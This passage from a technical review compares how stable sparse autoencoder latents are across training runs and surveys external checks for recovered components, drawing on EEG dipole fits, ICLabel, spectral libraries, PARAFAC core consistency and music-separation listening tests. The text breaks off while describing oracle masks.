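Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) ran the largest of these experiments in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and, for each latent in one SAE, counted how many of the other 95 SAEs had a latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. They called a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. About 52% were stable and 10% unstable.

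| Study | Model | SAEs compared | What counts as agreement | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M | 2 | Same partner by encoder and decoder, both cosines at least 0.7 | 42% of latents |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | 2 | Same rule | 30% of latents |
| Song and colleagues | Pythia-160M | 3 | Average absolute cosine after one-to-one matching | 0.80 |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | 96 | Cosine of at least 0.7 with some latent in at least 95% of other SAEs | 52% of latents |

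The results are hard to compare because the rules differ so much. A threshold of 0.7 is also fairly lenient, since it allows an angle of up to about 46 degrees, at which only about half of one direction's squared length lies along the other.

### Why the studies disagree about TopK

Paulo and Belrose found that TopK SAEs were less stable than ReLU SAEs, even at the same level of sparsity. Song and colleagues found the opposite, with TopK and BatchTopK the most stable of the seven kinds they tested. Both studies kept the order of the training data fixed, so data order can't explain the disagreement.

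Latents that are almost never active probably account for part of the disagreement. Song and colleagues' ReLU SAE had many of them, which lowered its average. If 40% of the latents hardly ever activate and match at a chance level of 0.15, and the other 60% match at 0.95, the average is 0.63. *Ablating Archetypes* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) reports that Paulo and Belrose have also suggested that differences in the number of dead latents may be involved.

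Reconstruction is another difference. Gerasimov and colleagues report it alongside stability for several kinds of SAE, all with 16,384 latents:

| SAE | Active latents | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReLU | 62 | 0.833 | 81% | 0.3% |
| ReLU | 91 | 0.856 | 76% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 62% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 50% | 11.8% |
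| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 60% | 3.8% |

ReLU SAEs are more stable than TopK SAEs, both when the two have about 60 active latents and when they explain about 86% of the variance. But no pair of SAEs in the table matches on both measures. With the same number of active latents, the ReLU SAE explains less of the variance, and to explain the same amount, it needs nearly three times as many active latents.

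I think Paulo and Belrose's result is the better guide to ReLU SAEs whose latents are mostly in use. Song and colleagues' result shows that a badly tuned ReLU SAE can do much worse. However, duplicates could still be inflating the stability scores of ReLU SAEs, since an SAE with several copies of the same latent has more chances of a good match.

### Different latents in the same subspace

Two SAEs can have no latents in common and still have found the same structure. Suppose one SAE has three latents along the axes of a three-dimensional space, and another has latents with these directions:

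(2, 2, −1)/3
(−1, 2, 2)/3
(2, −1, 2)/3

The two sets each contain three directions at right angles to one another, and both sets span the same space. But no direction in the second set has an absolute cosine above 0.67 with any direction in the first, so a cut-off of 0.7 would count all six latents as unshared.

Gerasimov and colleagues argue that many unstable latents are like this. In their GPT-2 experiment, the unstable latents occupied fewer dimensions than the stable ones. Their effective rank was about 59–65% of the full space, compared with 80–81% for the stable latents. The subspace that best captured the unstable latents of one SAE also captured those of other SAEs well. A classifier trained to recognise unstable latents in one SAE from their directions alone worked almost as well on another.

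The same effect appeared with planted features in 32 dimensions. Eighty features had unrelated directions, and another 20 all lay in one plane. The SAEs found the 80 almost every time, but a latent for one of the other 20 reappeared in only about a quarter of the runs.

The subspaces in GPT-2 are much larger than a plane, though. They span about 460 of 768 dimensions, or 60%, and even a random direction would have 60% of its squared length in a subspace that large. Overlap between the subspaces is therefore informative only to the extent that it exceeds 60%. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown every unstable latent arises this way.

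The unstable latents also seem to matter less. Removing a set of stable latents damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Automatic explanations of unstable latents often mentioned fragments of words, while those of stable latents more often mentioned phrases. Someone studying a rare concept might still need an unstable latent. In that case, describing the subspace would be safer than naming individual latents that will change in the next run.

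### The dispute over archetypal SAEs

Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, tried to make SAEs more stable by tying their latents to the data. An ordinary SAE can place its decoder directions anywhere. In an archetypal SAE, each one has to be a weighted average of real data points:

D = WC

Here each row of D is one decoder direction, the rows of C are reference points, and each row of W contains non-negative weights that sum to one. Using every data point would be too slow, so Fel and colleagues grouped the data with k-means clustering and used the 32,000 cluster centres as reference points. A relaxed version, RA-SAE, lets each direction move a limited distance from its weighted average of these points.

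"Archetypal SAE" tested stability by training each kind of sparse autoencoder (SAE) four times on activations from vision models, changing only the random seed. On DINOv2, when features were matched one-to-one between runs, their average cosine similarity was 0.927 for RA-SAE and 0.542 for an ordinary TopK SAE. Both explained about 89% of the variance. Two older factorisation methods were equally stable but explained only 55% and 67%, so RA-SAE seemed to offer their stability without the usual loss of explained variance.

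Brzozowski and Chung noticed that the archetypal SAEs had all started with the same decoder. Fel and colleagues' published code initialises W to the identity matrix, so the decoder D starts out equal to the cluster centres C. Runs that use the same cluster centres therefore begin with the same decoder, and only the encoder is initialised randomly. The ordinary SAEs in the comparison started with different random decoders.

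Brzozowski and Chung gave an ordinary TopK SAE the same cluster centres as its initial decoder to separate the effect of the starting point from that of the constraint. The table shows the average cosine distance (one minus the cosine) between matched latents, so lower values mean greater stability.

| SAE | Distance, DINOv2 | Explained variance, DINOv2 | Distance, Pythia-160M | Explained variance, Pythia-160M |
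| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TopK, random start | 0.433 | 0.573 | 0.200 | 0.937 |
| Archetypal, shared start | 0.243 | 0.542 | 0.170 | 0.758 |
| TopK, shared start | 0.068 | 0.570 | 0.112 | 0.914 |

The ordinary SAE with a shared start was the most stable in both cases, and it reconstructed better than the archetypal SAE. The archetypal constraint therefore wasn't needed for stability here and seems to have reduced it.

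Brzozowski and Chung also tracked the distance between runs during training on Pythia, this time measuring from each latent to its nearest neighbour. Ordinary TopK SAEs with random starts began far apart and ended at about 0.17. Archetypal SAEs with random weights began at 0.88 and fell only to about 0.35, though they shared the same cluster centres. With the original shared start, the distance stayed near zero throughout. Brzozowski and Chung use "stability" for agreement at the end of training and "stabilization" for runs that start apart and move together. Only stabilization suggests that the data determined the result.

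Their second criticism is that a large mean activation can raise the cosine between cluster centres, because all the centres share that offset. The vectors (3, 1, 0) and (3, 0, 1) have a cosine of 0.9, but if we subtract the common part, (3, 0, 0), the cosine is zero. In Brzozowski and Chung's data, the average cosine between different cluster centres was 0.30 for DINOv2 and 0.36 for Pythia. After they subtracted the mean activation, both were approximately zero.

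Fel and colleagues report standardising the data, which would have removed the offset. Brzozowski and Chung found no such step in the public notebook or software library. This doesn't establish how Fel and colleagues produced their published figures, since they could have standardised the data elsewhere. But those figures hint at a common direction. The stable rank of a dictionary is the total squared length of its directions divided by the part that lies along the dominant direction. It was 5.9 for RA-SAE and 142 for TopK, so one direction accounted for 17% of the total in RA-SAE and less than 1% in TopK. Fel and colleagues treat a low rank as a sign of useful structure, but a shared offset would also lower the rank.

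The criticism about the starting point is stronger because it holds however the data were prepared. Its main weakness is the small scale of the new experiments. For vision, Brzozowski and Chung used only images of rabbits, whereas Fel and colleagues trained on all of ImageNet. Brzozowski and Chung also didn't try other settings, so the constraint might help under conditions they didn't test.

The dispute also doesn't affect some of Fel and colleagues' other results. They made collages of known objects and checked whether each object had its own latent. On DINOv2, RA-SAE scored 94% and TopK 81%. This test doesn't compare runs, so a shared start can't inflate the scores in the same way. But starting from cluster centres might itself help an SAE find the objects. Giving an ordinary SAE the same start would show whether the constraint improves the score further.

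Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in its Gemma Scope collection was trained with the same random seed. They suspect that this shared starting point helped another group find matching latents in SAEs trained on neighbouring layers.

### Attempts to make SAEs more stable

Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, blame much of the instability on the one-step encoder, as Nelson and colleagues did. Their method, ConSDL, replaces the encoder with an optimisation problem that it solves for each input to find which latents should be active. It then recalculates the latents' values without the sparsity penalty, because the penalty makes them too small. During training, it also penalises latents that are active together and point in similar directions.

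ConSDL was compared with six kinds of SAE on two vision models and two language models, using three dictionary sizes, three levels of sparsity and three seeds. Its matched directions had an average cosine of 0.84, and the activations of its matched latents had an average correlation of 0.78. These scores are 17.6% and 35.9% higher than the averages for the six SAEs. Compared with the best SAE on each measure, the cosine is only 1.9% higher and the correlation is 13.3% higher, so the main improvement is in the stability of the activations.

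This is a better result than Nelson and colleagues had with iSAE-ME, which was highly repeatable only on synthetic data. ConSDL takes longer to train than an ordinary SAE, and Choi and colleagues haven't tested it on models with billions of parameters.

Their experiments also show that duplicate latents can inflate the score. When they removed the penalty on similar latents, the average cosine between runs on the vision model CLIP rose from 0.78 to 0.85, but the number of duplicates among the 12,288 latents rose from one to 5,564. If two SAEs both have ten copies of the same easy latent, all ten pairs match. Researchers should therefore report the number of duplicates alongside a stability score, or remove the duplicates before computing it.

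A much simpler remedy is to penalise large weights. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, added a small penalty on the squared weights of TopK SAEs trained on Pythia-70M. The shared fraction of live latents, measured by nearly the same rule that Paulo and Belrose used, rose from under 2% to about 35%.

However, about 90% of the latents died. In the setting Jedryszek and Crook examined most closely, 1,699 out of 16,384 were still alive. If 35% of these were shared, the number of shared latents rose from at most 330 to roughly 600. But Paulo and Belrose found that smaller SAEs are more stable, and Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit comes from the reduced size. They didn't test this by training an ordinary SAE with about 1,700 latents.

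They also tested steering, which means adding a latent's direction to the activations to change what the model writes. The success rate rose from 6.3% to 13.0% with the penalised SAE, but only among latents with a valid explanation. This excluded 115 of the 300 latents sampled from the penalised SAE and none from the other. If we counted every attempt with those 115 as a failure, the penalised SAE's rate would be 8.0%.

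### What agreement between runs can establish

Stability can expose some failures that other scores miss. Korznikov and colleagues' barely trained SAEs did well on several evaluations, but they would have almost nothing in common if they started from different seeds. The test needs different seeds because these SAEs would agree almost perfectly if they all had the same starting point. Gerasimov and colleagues ran a similar check by training SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. Few latents were stable, although automatic explanations of them could still score highly.

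Repeated runs can also put an upper limit on recovery. Suppose an SAE has as many latents as there are features. For one feature with direction f, let m be the average, over many independent runs, of the unit direction that matches it. The average cosine between two runs is ‖m‖², and the average cosine with the truth is m·f, which can't exceed ‖m‖. So on average

cosine with the truth ≤ √(cosine between runs)

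Choosing the best pairing between runs can only raise the agreement, so the limit also applies to the average over all features. If the pairwise MCC is 0.80, the MCC with the true features is at most 0.89, and if it is 0.5, the MCC with the true features is at most 0.71. Psychologists use the same rule for tests, whose correlation with what they are meant to measure can't exceed the square root of their reliability.

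There is no corresponding lower limit, because every run can make the same mistake. If every run learned the hedged "animal" latent from the earlier example, the agreement between runs would be 1, but the cosine with the true direction would be 0.89. Principal component analysis, a more extreme case, gives the same answer every time, as Himberg and Hyvärinen point out, but it generally can't separate two voices.

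Some evidence suggests that more stable SAEs also recover the planted features better. Across Choi and colleagues' synthetic tests, the correlation between stability and recovery was 0.90 for directions and 0.99 for activations. Song and colleagues found that the pairwise MCC was in practice a lower bound on the MCC with the planted features. But all these data were sparse sums of independent or simply grouped features, which do little to cause feature hedging or absorption. Stability could be a much worse guide to recovery when the features are hierarchical.

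Some of the scores were also close to chance. In one of Song and colleagues' tests, 80 latents had to represent 800 features in 20 dimensions. The MCC with the planted features was 0.74, but with so few dimensions, random directions would score about 0.67. The pairwise MCC was 0.62, compared with a little over 0.5 for random directions.

Instability doesn't prove that a latent is wrong either. When Song and colleagues gave an SAE 160 latents for 80 planted features, its MCC with the features was 0.95, but the pairwise MCC between runs was only 0.77 because the spare latents differed. Too few latents can also cause instability. If two SAEs each learned a random quarter of the features perfectly, they would share only a quarter of their latents, although every latent in both would be correct. The limit on recovery doesn't apply in either case, because the numbers of latents and features differ.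 An unstable latent needs other evidence before we rely on it, but we shouldn't discard it automatically.

### Which sources of randomness to vary

A useful test has to vary anything that might have produced the result by accident. For an SAE, the most obvious candidates are the starting weights of the encoder and decoder. If a method calculates its starting point from the data, as archetypal SAEs do, each run should repeat that calculation with a new seed and a different sample. Researchers can show how far apart the runs started by reporting the distance between them before training as well as after.

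The training data should vary too, which few SAE studies have tried. Paulo and Belrose, Song and colleagues, and Gerasimov and colleagues all trained every SAE on the same data in the same order. Fel and colleagues saw a similar pattern of instability when they changed the data, but they changed only 5% or 10% of it. Training on two separate halves, as chemists do, would be a harder test. This test would matter most for rare features. A feature active on one token in ten million appears only about 50 times in the 500 million tokens that Song and colleagues used, and about 25 times in each half.

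It helps to vary the starting weights and the data separately before varying them together, as ICASSO allows. If SAEs with different starting weights agree but SAEs trained on different halves of the data don't, the remedy is more data. If SAEs disagree even on identical data, more text of the same kind may not help much. Gerasimov and colleagues trained on up to 10 billion tokens, and the share of unstable latents levelled off at about 8%.

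A claim about networks in general, rather than one particular network, also requires retraining the network. Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar (*PHYSSAE*, 2026) did this with small networks that solve physics equations. For each of six equations, they trained three networks and then three SAEs on each network, 54 SAEs in all. With this design, researchers can tell how much of the variation comes from the SAE and how much from the network. They can't compare directions between networks, because two networks can represent the same feature in unrelated directions, but they can give both networks the same inputs and compare which ones activate each latent.

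## Evidence when the true sources are unknown

Repeated runs can agree on a wrong answer, so when the true sources are unknown, researchers need an external criterion to tell whether a component is real. An external criterion is a property that real sources should have and that the method's training doesn't reward. Having the property is only weak evidence that a component is real if training rewards it, and lacking the property is only weak evidence against the component if real sources often lack it too.

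Most methods minimise reconstruction error, so it is not an external criterion. Measuring it on new data detects overfitting but not blending. It also can't rank ICA methods when there are as many components as channels, because they all have zero error.

### What a brain source looks like from outside

EEG researchers have one of the best external criteria, because they know how currents in the brain reach the scalp. The pyramidal cells of the cortex are arranged side by side, and when they are active, current enters each cell at one end and leaves at the other. Phillips, Vakilna and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Inferring neural sources from electroencephalography* that one cell contributes about 20 femtoampere-metres and that a typical response on the scalp is about 10 nanoampere-metres, so at least half a million cells must act together. From a distance, a small patch of these cells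 is equivalent to a single current dipole, with one location, direction and strength.

*Resolving the mesoscopic missing link* reports a test of this physics using electrodes inside the cortex of macaques, whose folded brains are more like ours than rodent brains are. A dipole calculated from the currents within a column of cortex represented the column's pyramidal cells well, and the scalp pattern predicted from it was indistinguishable from EEG responses that others had reported.

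To test an ICA component, we take its scalp map a and search for the dipole whose predicted map â comes closest. The residual variance is the part of the map that the dipole can't explain:

residual variance = ‖a − â‖² / ‖a‖²

If the dipole's strength is set to give the best fit, the residual variance equals 1 − c², where c is the cosine between the two maps. A residual variance of 10% corresponds to a cosine of 0.95, and 5% to 0.97. The dipole has only six adjustable numbers, three for its position and three for its direction and strength, to fit a map that may have dozens of values. The dipolarity of a decomposition is the share of its components whose residual variance is below a chosen cut-off.

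### Comparing 22 algorithms

Delorme and colleagues used this test to compare 22 algorithms on the same recordings. The volunteers memorised letters on a screen while 71 channels recorded about 300,000 time points per person. The researchers dropped one of the 14 recordings because every algorithm failed on it. None of the algorithms used electrode positions, so nothing in them favoured dipole-like maps.

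The researchers also measured how well each algorithm did what ICA is supposed to do. Mutual information measures how much a set of signals have in common, and it is zero if they are independent. Calculating it directly for 71 signals isn't feasible, because it depends on their joint entropy, the unpredictability of all of them together. But if y = Wx, the joint entropy of y is that of x plus log |det W|. When we subtract the mutual information of the components from that of the channels, the joint entropy cancels:

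reduction = Σ h(xᵢ) − Σ h(yᵢ) + log |det W|

Here h is the entropy of a single signal, which is easy to estimate. The table gives some of the results, using a cut-off of 10% residual variance.

| Algorithm | Mutual information removed (kbit/s) | Near-dipolar components |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AMICA | 43.12 | 48.6% |
| Extended Infomax | 43.02 | 43.8% |
| FastICA | 42.71 | 35.5% |
| SOBI | 42.51 | 24.5% |
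| Sphering | 42.34 | 87.0% |
| PCA | 41.86 | 4.4% |
| ERICA | 38.78 | 39.7% |

AMICA, a form of ICA that also learns the distribution of each source, ranked first among the ICA methods on both measures. It removed only 3% more mutual information than principal component analysis (PCA) but found eleven times as many near-dipolar components. Across 18 of the algorithms, with a stricter cut-off of 5%, the mutual information removed accounted for 96% of the variation in dipolarity. The better algorithms also located four familiar kinds of brain source more consistently across people.

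Sphering has to be left out of this comparison because its dipolarity is a by-product of the method and so can't serve as an external criterion. Sphering removes the correlations between channels while keeping each component's map centred on one electrode, and such a map always resembles that of a dipole just beneath the electrode.

Leaving out the other three algorithms is harder to justify. Delorme and colleagues say they excluded SONS, eeA and ERICA because these removed less mutual information than sphering, but so did six of the 18 they kept, including PCA. The published averages at the 10% cut-off give an r² of 0.93 for the 18 algorithms and 0.02 with the other three included. They suggest that the three algorithms' default settings didn't suit recordings with so many channels. That is plausible for eeA and ERICA, which removed far less mutual information than even PCA. So the finding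 is that, among ICA methods that are working properly, the ones that separate signals better also find more near-dipolar components. But an algorithm can find many near-dipolar components without separating the signals well, as ERICA did.

The result is also an average. Within single recordings, the mean r² was 0.64, and one person's data out of the 13 showed no positive relationship. The researchers chose the recordings partly by how dipolar earlier ICA results looked, taking seven with good results and seven with poor ones, so the percentages may not be typical.

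### Sources that aren't dipoles

Some real brain activity doesn't come from a small patch. According to *Taking the EEG Back Into the Brain*, an epileptic discharge can involve 10 to 20 square centimetres of cortex, the area of a disc up to 5 centimetres across. *On the blind source separation of human electroencephalogram by approximate joint diagonalization* (2008) calls the dipole approximation untenable for sources spread over large areas, and notes that some waves travel across the cortex. A travelling wave has no fixed scalp map, so no single column of A could describe it. Delorme and colleagues accept that sleep waves and some seizures may behave this way, and that two connected patches, or two eyes, need two dipoles.

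*A tutorial on generalized eigendecomposition for denoising, contrast enhancement, and dimension reduction* (2021) objects that thinking may involve widely distributed activity, and that noise can make a map look non-dipolar even when the component's time course is right. Phillips and colleagues say that the nature of neural sources is still debated and that newer models spread the currents throughout the brain.

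A component that fits a single dipole well can still give the wrong location. *Extracting seizure onset from surface EEG with Independent Component Analysis* (2021) cites a simulation in which a single dipole fitted large patches of cortex almost as well as small ones, but the dipoles for the large patches were too deep.

Dipolarity and stability can also conflict. In *The influence of motor tasks and cut-off parameter selection*, researchers recorded EEG during three tasks and used RELICA to measure how repeatable the components were. Fast walking gave the most repeatable components but the least dipolar ones, possibly because walking adds strong, regular interference from muscles and moving cables, which ICA finds every time.

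### Labels from people

Researchers can't use dipole fits to distinguish a brain source from a neck muscle, since both may be compact. Experienced researchers also use other clues. Mains interference peaks at 50 or 60 hertz, the heartbeat has a characteristic shape, and muscle activity is strong above about 20 to 30 hertz. In *ICLabel*, Pion-Tonachini, Kreutz-Delgado and Makeig (2019) trained a neural network to classify components in this way as brain, muscle, eye, heart, line noise, channel noise or other.

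Most of the training labels came from non-experts. More than 250 website visitors, many of unknown skill, suggested over 34,000 labels for about 8,000 components. An algorithm combined these suggestions into 5,937 usable labels, giving more weight to people who tended to agree with others. A label could be split between categories, such as "eye" and "muscle". Six experts then labelled a separate test set of 130 components from ten recordings.

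On the test set, ICLabel's balanced accuracy was 0.84 for brain against everything else and 0.60 for all seven classes, where guessing would give 0.50 and 0.14. Balanced accuracy is the share of each class labeled correctly, averaged over the classes. Experts often disagree about labels, so some of the labels counted as wrong may be right. The result for the heart class is meaningless because the test set had only one heart component.

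A "brain" label from ICLabel means that trained people would probably call the component a brain source. Nobody had checked the labels against electrodes inside the head. Pion-Tonachini and colleagues also say that with 64 or more channels, most components usually belong under "other", either because they are noise or because ICA failed to separate them.

### Spectral libraries

Analysts of hyperspectral images can compare a recovered endmember with spectra measured in a laboratory, such as those in the US Geological Survey's large published library. They usually score the match by the spectral angle. Many minerals have absorption bands at known wavelengths, for reasons chemists understand. Kaolinite, a clay mineral, has a pair of bands near 2.2 micrometres because of the bonds between its aluminium and hydroxyl groups. If a method that was never given the library returns a spectrum with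 those bands, that is good evidence for kaolinite.

Even an endmember for the right material rarely matches its library spectrum perfectly, because grain size, moisture and the atmosphere all change a spectrum. The test is also worthless for one common family of methods, which choose their endmembers from the library. Those endmembers match a library spectrum exactly, whether or not the material is in the scene.

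Such a method can choose the wrong materials and still reconstruct the spectrum well. Suppose that, at three wavelengths, material A reflects (0.6, 0.4, 0.5) of the light and material B reflects (0.2, 0.6, 0.5). A pixel with equal parts of each has the spectrum (0.4, 0.5, 0.5). If the library also contains a material C with the spectrum (0.41, 0.50, 0.49), then C alone reconstructs the pixel to within 2%, and its spectral angle from the pixel is only 1 degree. A preference for fewer materials, or a little noise, would be enough to make the method choose C. Real cameras have hundreds of bands, so matches this close are less common, but many minerals have similar spectra.

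The linear model often left out one of the three clays in a sample of Koirala and colleagues' real clay powders. If these wrong proportions gave the smallest reconstruction error, the true proportions must have given a larger one.

### Core consistency

Chemists who use PARAFAC have to decide how many compounds to look for. Adding a compound always improves the fit, so they can't use the fit to choose the number. In 2003 Rasmus Bro and Henk Kiers proposed a diagnostic called core consistency, which tests PARAFAC's assumption that each compound's emission spectrum combines only with its own excitation spectrum and concentrations.

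The chemist first fits PARAFAC with R compounds, then keeps the concentrations c, emission spectra e and excitation spectra f fixed, and fits a looser model to the same data:

xᵢⱼₖ ≈ Σ gₚqᵣ cᵢₚ eⱼq fᵣₖ

The sum runs over every combination of p, q and r, so any concentration profile can now go with any pair of spectra. If PARAFAC is right, the weight g should be 1 when p, q and r are the same compound and 0 otherwise. Calling these ideal values t,

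core consistency = 100 × (1 − Σ (gₚqᵣ − tₚqᵣ)² / R)

With two compounds there are eight weights. If each is off by 0.05, the squared errors add up to 0.02 and the core consistency is 99%. With three compounds there are 27 weights, and if two that should be 0 are 1 instead, the core consistency is 33%. It can be negative. Chemists usually accept values near 100% and become suspicious below about 50%. They typically add compounds to the model one at a time and stop before the value drops sharply.

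It has several known failures:

- A model with one compound always scores 100, because its only weight is the overall scale, which PARAFAC has already fitted. The score is the same if the sample contains five compounds.
- A model with too few compounds can score well by treating two that vary together as one.
- Similar spectra magnify noise. If two compounds have profiles with a cosine of 0.95 in each of the three factors, the fit can magnify noise by a factor of 4.5 in each, or about 89 in all, and a correct model may then score badly.
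- Correct models with many compounds can score low, which is a familiar problem with fluorescence data from natural water.

Core consistency is only partly external evidence. Fitting a PARAFAC model doesn't directly optimize it, but it is calculated from the same data and the fitted profiles, without any chemical knowledge. When chemists have a candidate compound, they also compare the recovered spectrum with the pure compound's, because that comparison is independent evidence.

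We could test an SAE's assumption that features simply add up by loosening it and checking whether the fit improves, although this is a suggestion and not an established test. After training, we could let the decoder add a separate direction for each pair of latents that are active together. If these extra directions greatly improved the reconstruction of new activations, the features would not simply add up. An SAE with 4,096 latents has over 8 million pairs, so we would have to include only the pairs that are often active together.

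### Listening tests

Audio researchers often have the true sources, but when the goal is audio that sounds good, matching those sources matters only as a way to achieve it. So they ask people to listen. Usually, a listener rates each of several versions of the same clip from 0 to 100. The versions include the unlabeled original and a deliberately muffled copy, which let researchers identify people who aren't paying attention.

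Jaffe and Burgoyne (2025), in *Musical Source Separation Bake-Off*, ran such a test online with ten-second clips from all 50 MUSDB18 test tracks. They collected about 30 ratings per track for several old and new systems and used Kendall's τ to compare each listener's ranking with the ranking by SDR. Kendall's τ is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Without ties, a τ of 0.2 means that the rankings put 60% of pairs in the same order, compared with 50% expected by chance.

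| Stem | SDR | SI-SAR | CLAP distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vocals | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| Drums | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Bass | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.19 |
| Other | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Average | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.16 |

SDR matched listeners' judgements on about 66% of pairs for vocals and 54% for bass. The artefact score SI-SAR did as well as SDR on average, while the corresponding interference score had a τ of only 0.07, so listeners seem to have minded artefacts such as burbling more than interference such as a faint guitar. The last column shows an embedding-based metric, which uses a neural network called CLAP to convert short stretches of sound into lists of numbers, then compares the distribution of these lists for the output with that for the original. It had the best τ in the table for drums and bass but was useless for vocals.

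Part of the disagreement comes from the listeners. Only 40% of the ratings passed all four of the study's quality checks, although Jaffe and Burgoyne reached the same overall findings using only those ratings. Bereuter and Sontacchi (2026), in *Embedding-Based Intrusive Evaluation Metrics for Musical Source Separation Using MERT Representations*, reused most of the study's ratings but averaged them over listeners first and compared clips from different songs. SDR's rank correlation with the averaged ratings was 0.46 overall and 0.69 for vocals, on a measure that tends to give higher values than Kendall's τ. SDR is therefore a better guide to the average opinion than to any one person's. *Perceptual Errors in Music Source Separation* (2025) likewise found that SDR generally follows the ratings but misses some errors that people find serious.

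Bereuter and Sontacchi's own metric directly compares embeddings of the output and the original from MERT, a network trained on music. Its correlation with the same ratings was 0.69 overall and 0.78 for vocals. They also compared it with SDR on ratings of singing voices from two kinds of system. For systems that filter the mixture, SDR had a correlation of 0.68. For generative systems, which synthesise a new voice, SDR's correlation fell to 0.18, while the MERT metric still had a correlation of 0.71. *Towards Reliable Objective Evaluation Metrics for Generative Singing Voice Separation Models* (2025) gives a likely reason: a generated voice can be related to the original in a nonlinear way, which SDR counts as error. A metric that works for existing methods may therefore need to be checked again when new kinds of methods appear.

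All these metrics need the original recording. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *SAM Audio Judge*, trained a model that doesn't. It takes the mixture, the separated sound and a description of what to extract, such as "dog barking", and predicts four ratings from 1 to 5:

- recall, or whether all of the target sound is there;
- precision, or how well the system removed everything else;
- faithfulness, or how much the target sounds as it did in the mixture;
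- overall quality.

The training data came from 128 raters, whom the researchers selected using a small set of expert-scored clips. Three raters scored each clip, and the researchers kept it only if the three scores differed by no more than one point. This gave 358 hours of fairly reliable examples but removed the clips on which people disagree, so the model's accuracy on such clips is uncertain.

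Wang and colleagues report that the model's scores agree closely with human ratings. They also suggest using it to filter training data and to choose the best of several outputs. Both uses are sensible, but a system developed that way would have been optimised for the model's scores, so a high score from the same model would no longer be external evidence. New listening tests would still be needed, and these can also reveal unexpected faults. In *Music Source Separation via Stem Discovery*, Kallinen, Moliner and colleagues (2026) learned from listeners that the audio encoding was the limiting factor in their generative separator.

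### Explanations as evidence for SAE latents

For SAEs, the most common evidence of this kind is that a latent has a readable meaning. Since nobody can read thousands of latents, researchers automate the process. In 2023, researchers at OpenAI had GPT-4 explain individual neurons of the much smaller GPT-2, and others later adapted the method to SAEs. It has three steps:

1. Collect passages on which the latent is strongly active, and ask a language model what they have in common. It might answer "words beginning with S".
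2. Give this explanation, without the activations, to a second model along with new passages. The second model predicts how active the latent is on each word or, in a cheaper version, which passages activate it at all.
3. Compare the predictions with the real activations, using a correlation for the first version and the share of correct answers for the second.

The score depends heavily on the passages in the second step. The section on kinds of error describes a latent that is active on most words beginning with S but not on "short". A test might use 50 words that activate this latent and 50 random words that don't. If one of the random words is "short", the model wrongly predicts that the latent is active there, and the score is 99%. If all 50 inactive words were S-words that the latent misses, the score would be 50%. The usual test therefore mostly measures whether the latent's activations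 fit the explanation, and it barely registers absorption because it rarely includes words where the latent should have been active but wasn't.

An SAE's training doesn't reward readable latents, so in that respect readability is an external criterion, like dipolarity. But it falls short on the other half of the definition. Physics determines what the scalp map of a compact brain source must look like, while no comparable theory implies that a neural network's features must have short descriptions in English. A network could use a property of text that people have no word for, and the latent for it would score badly. Blends can also score well. If a latent responds strongly to dogs and weakly to birds, a language model can describe it as "dogs" and still predict its strongest activations correctly.

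A good dipole fit is also unlikely to occur by chance. Only 4% of PCA's components passed, although PCA explains as much variance as ICA when it keeps every component. Explanations are a much less selective test, and even SAEs with random parts can score well on them, as the next section describes. The eigendecomposition tutorial lists as one of its method's assumptions that components should "look reasonable" to the researcher, and warns that such expectations can bias an analysis. A readable label is roughly that kind of evidence, though the prediction step makes it more rigorous.

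ICLabel is a closer parallel than dipolarity, since it also predicts what a person would call a component. But EEG researchers can record eye movements and heartbeats separately, using extra electrodes beside the eyes or on the chest. The nearest equivalent for a network is a label that comes from the text and not from the latent, such as the language a document is written in. If a latent labeled "French" is active throughout French documents and inactive in others, including ones that merely mention France, that is stronger evidence than a plausible explanation of its top passages, though it supports only the claim that the latent tracks French.

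An equivalent of the dipole fit would have to start from how the network works. Researchers know the network's weights exactly, and SAEs usually train on activations without using the weights. If the network uses a feature, some later component should respond more strongly to the feature's direction than to a random direction with the same typical strength. We could calculate this from the weights and, following Delorme and colleagues, check whether the SAEs that do better on planted features also have more latents that pass this test. The approach is untested and would need a careful baseline, because later components may respond strongly to any direction in which the activations vary a lot, including a blend of two features. Changing a latent and watching the network's output, which a later section covers, is a more direct way to test whether the network uses that latent.

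## Upper bounds, random baselines and tests of the metrics

Suppose a single SAE latent detects labelled concepts with an accuracy of 0.72. To judge that score, we need to know what a worthless SAE and the best possible SAE would score. If guessing scores 0.50 and the maximum possible score is 0.75, the SAE is close to perfect. But if an SAE with random directions scores 0.69, training has added very little.

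Audio researchers can get a simple lower reference point by scoring the unprocessed mixture as if it were a system's output. Suppose one of two unrelated voices is 5 dB louder than the other. The mixture's SI-SDR is then 5 dB for the louder voice and −5 dB for the quieter one. A system that scores 10 dB on both has improved them by 5 and 15 dB respectively, so it gets more credit for the quieter voice, which is harder to separate. Papers on speech separation usually report this improvement instead of the raw score.

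### Oracle masks

Audio researchers use an oracle, a method that is given the true sources, as an upper reference point. Many systems of the 2010s worked by masking. They split the mixture into cells by time and frequency, then multiplied each cell by a number that keeps or suppresses it. An oracle calculates these numbers from the true sources. The ideal binary mask, for example, keeps a cell if the wanted voice is stronger there and otherwise sets it to zero.

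In 2018, Le Roux and colleagues listed how much four oracle masks improved SI-SDR on WSJ0-2mix and compared them with Conv-TasNet, the best system at the time. The last column shows the masks' scores after five rounds of an algorithm that corrects the phases.

| Method | Improvement (dB) | After phase correction (dB) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Magnitude ratio mask | 12.7 | 13.7 |
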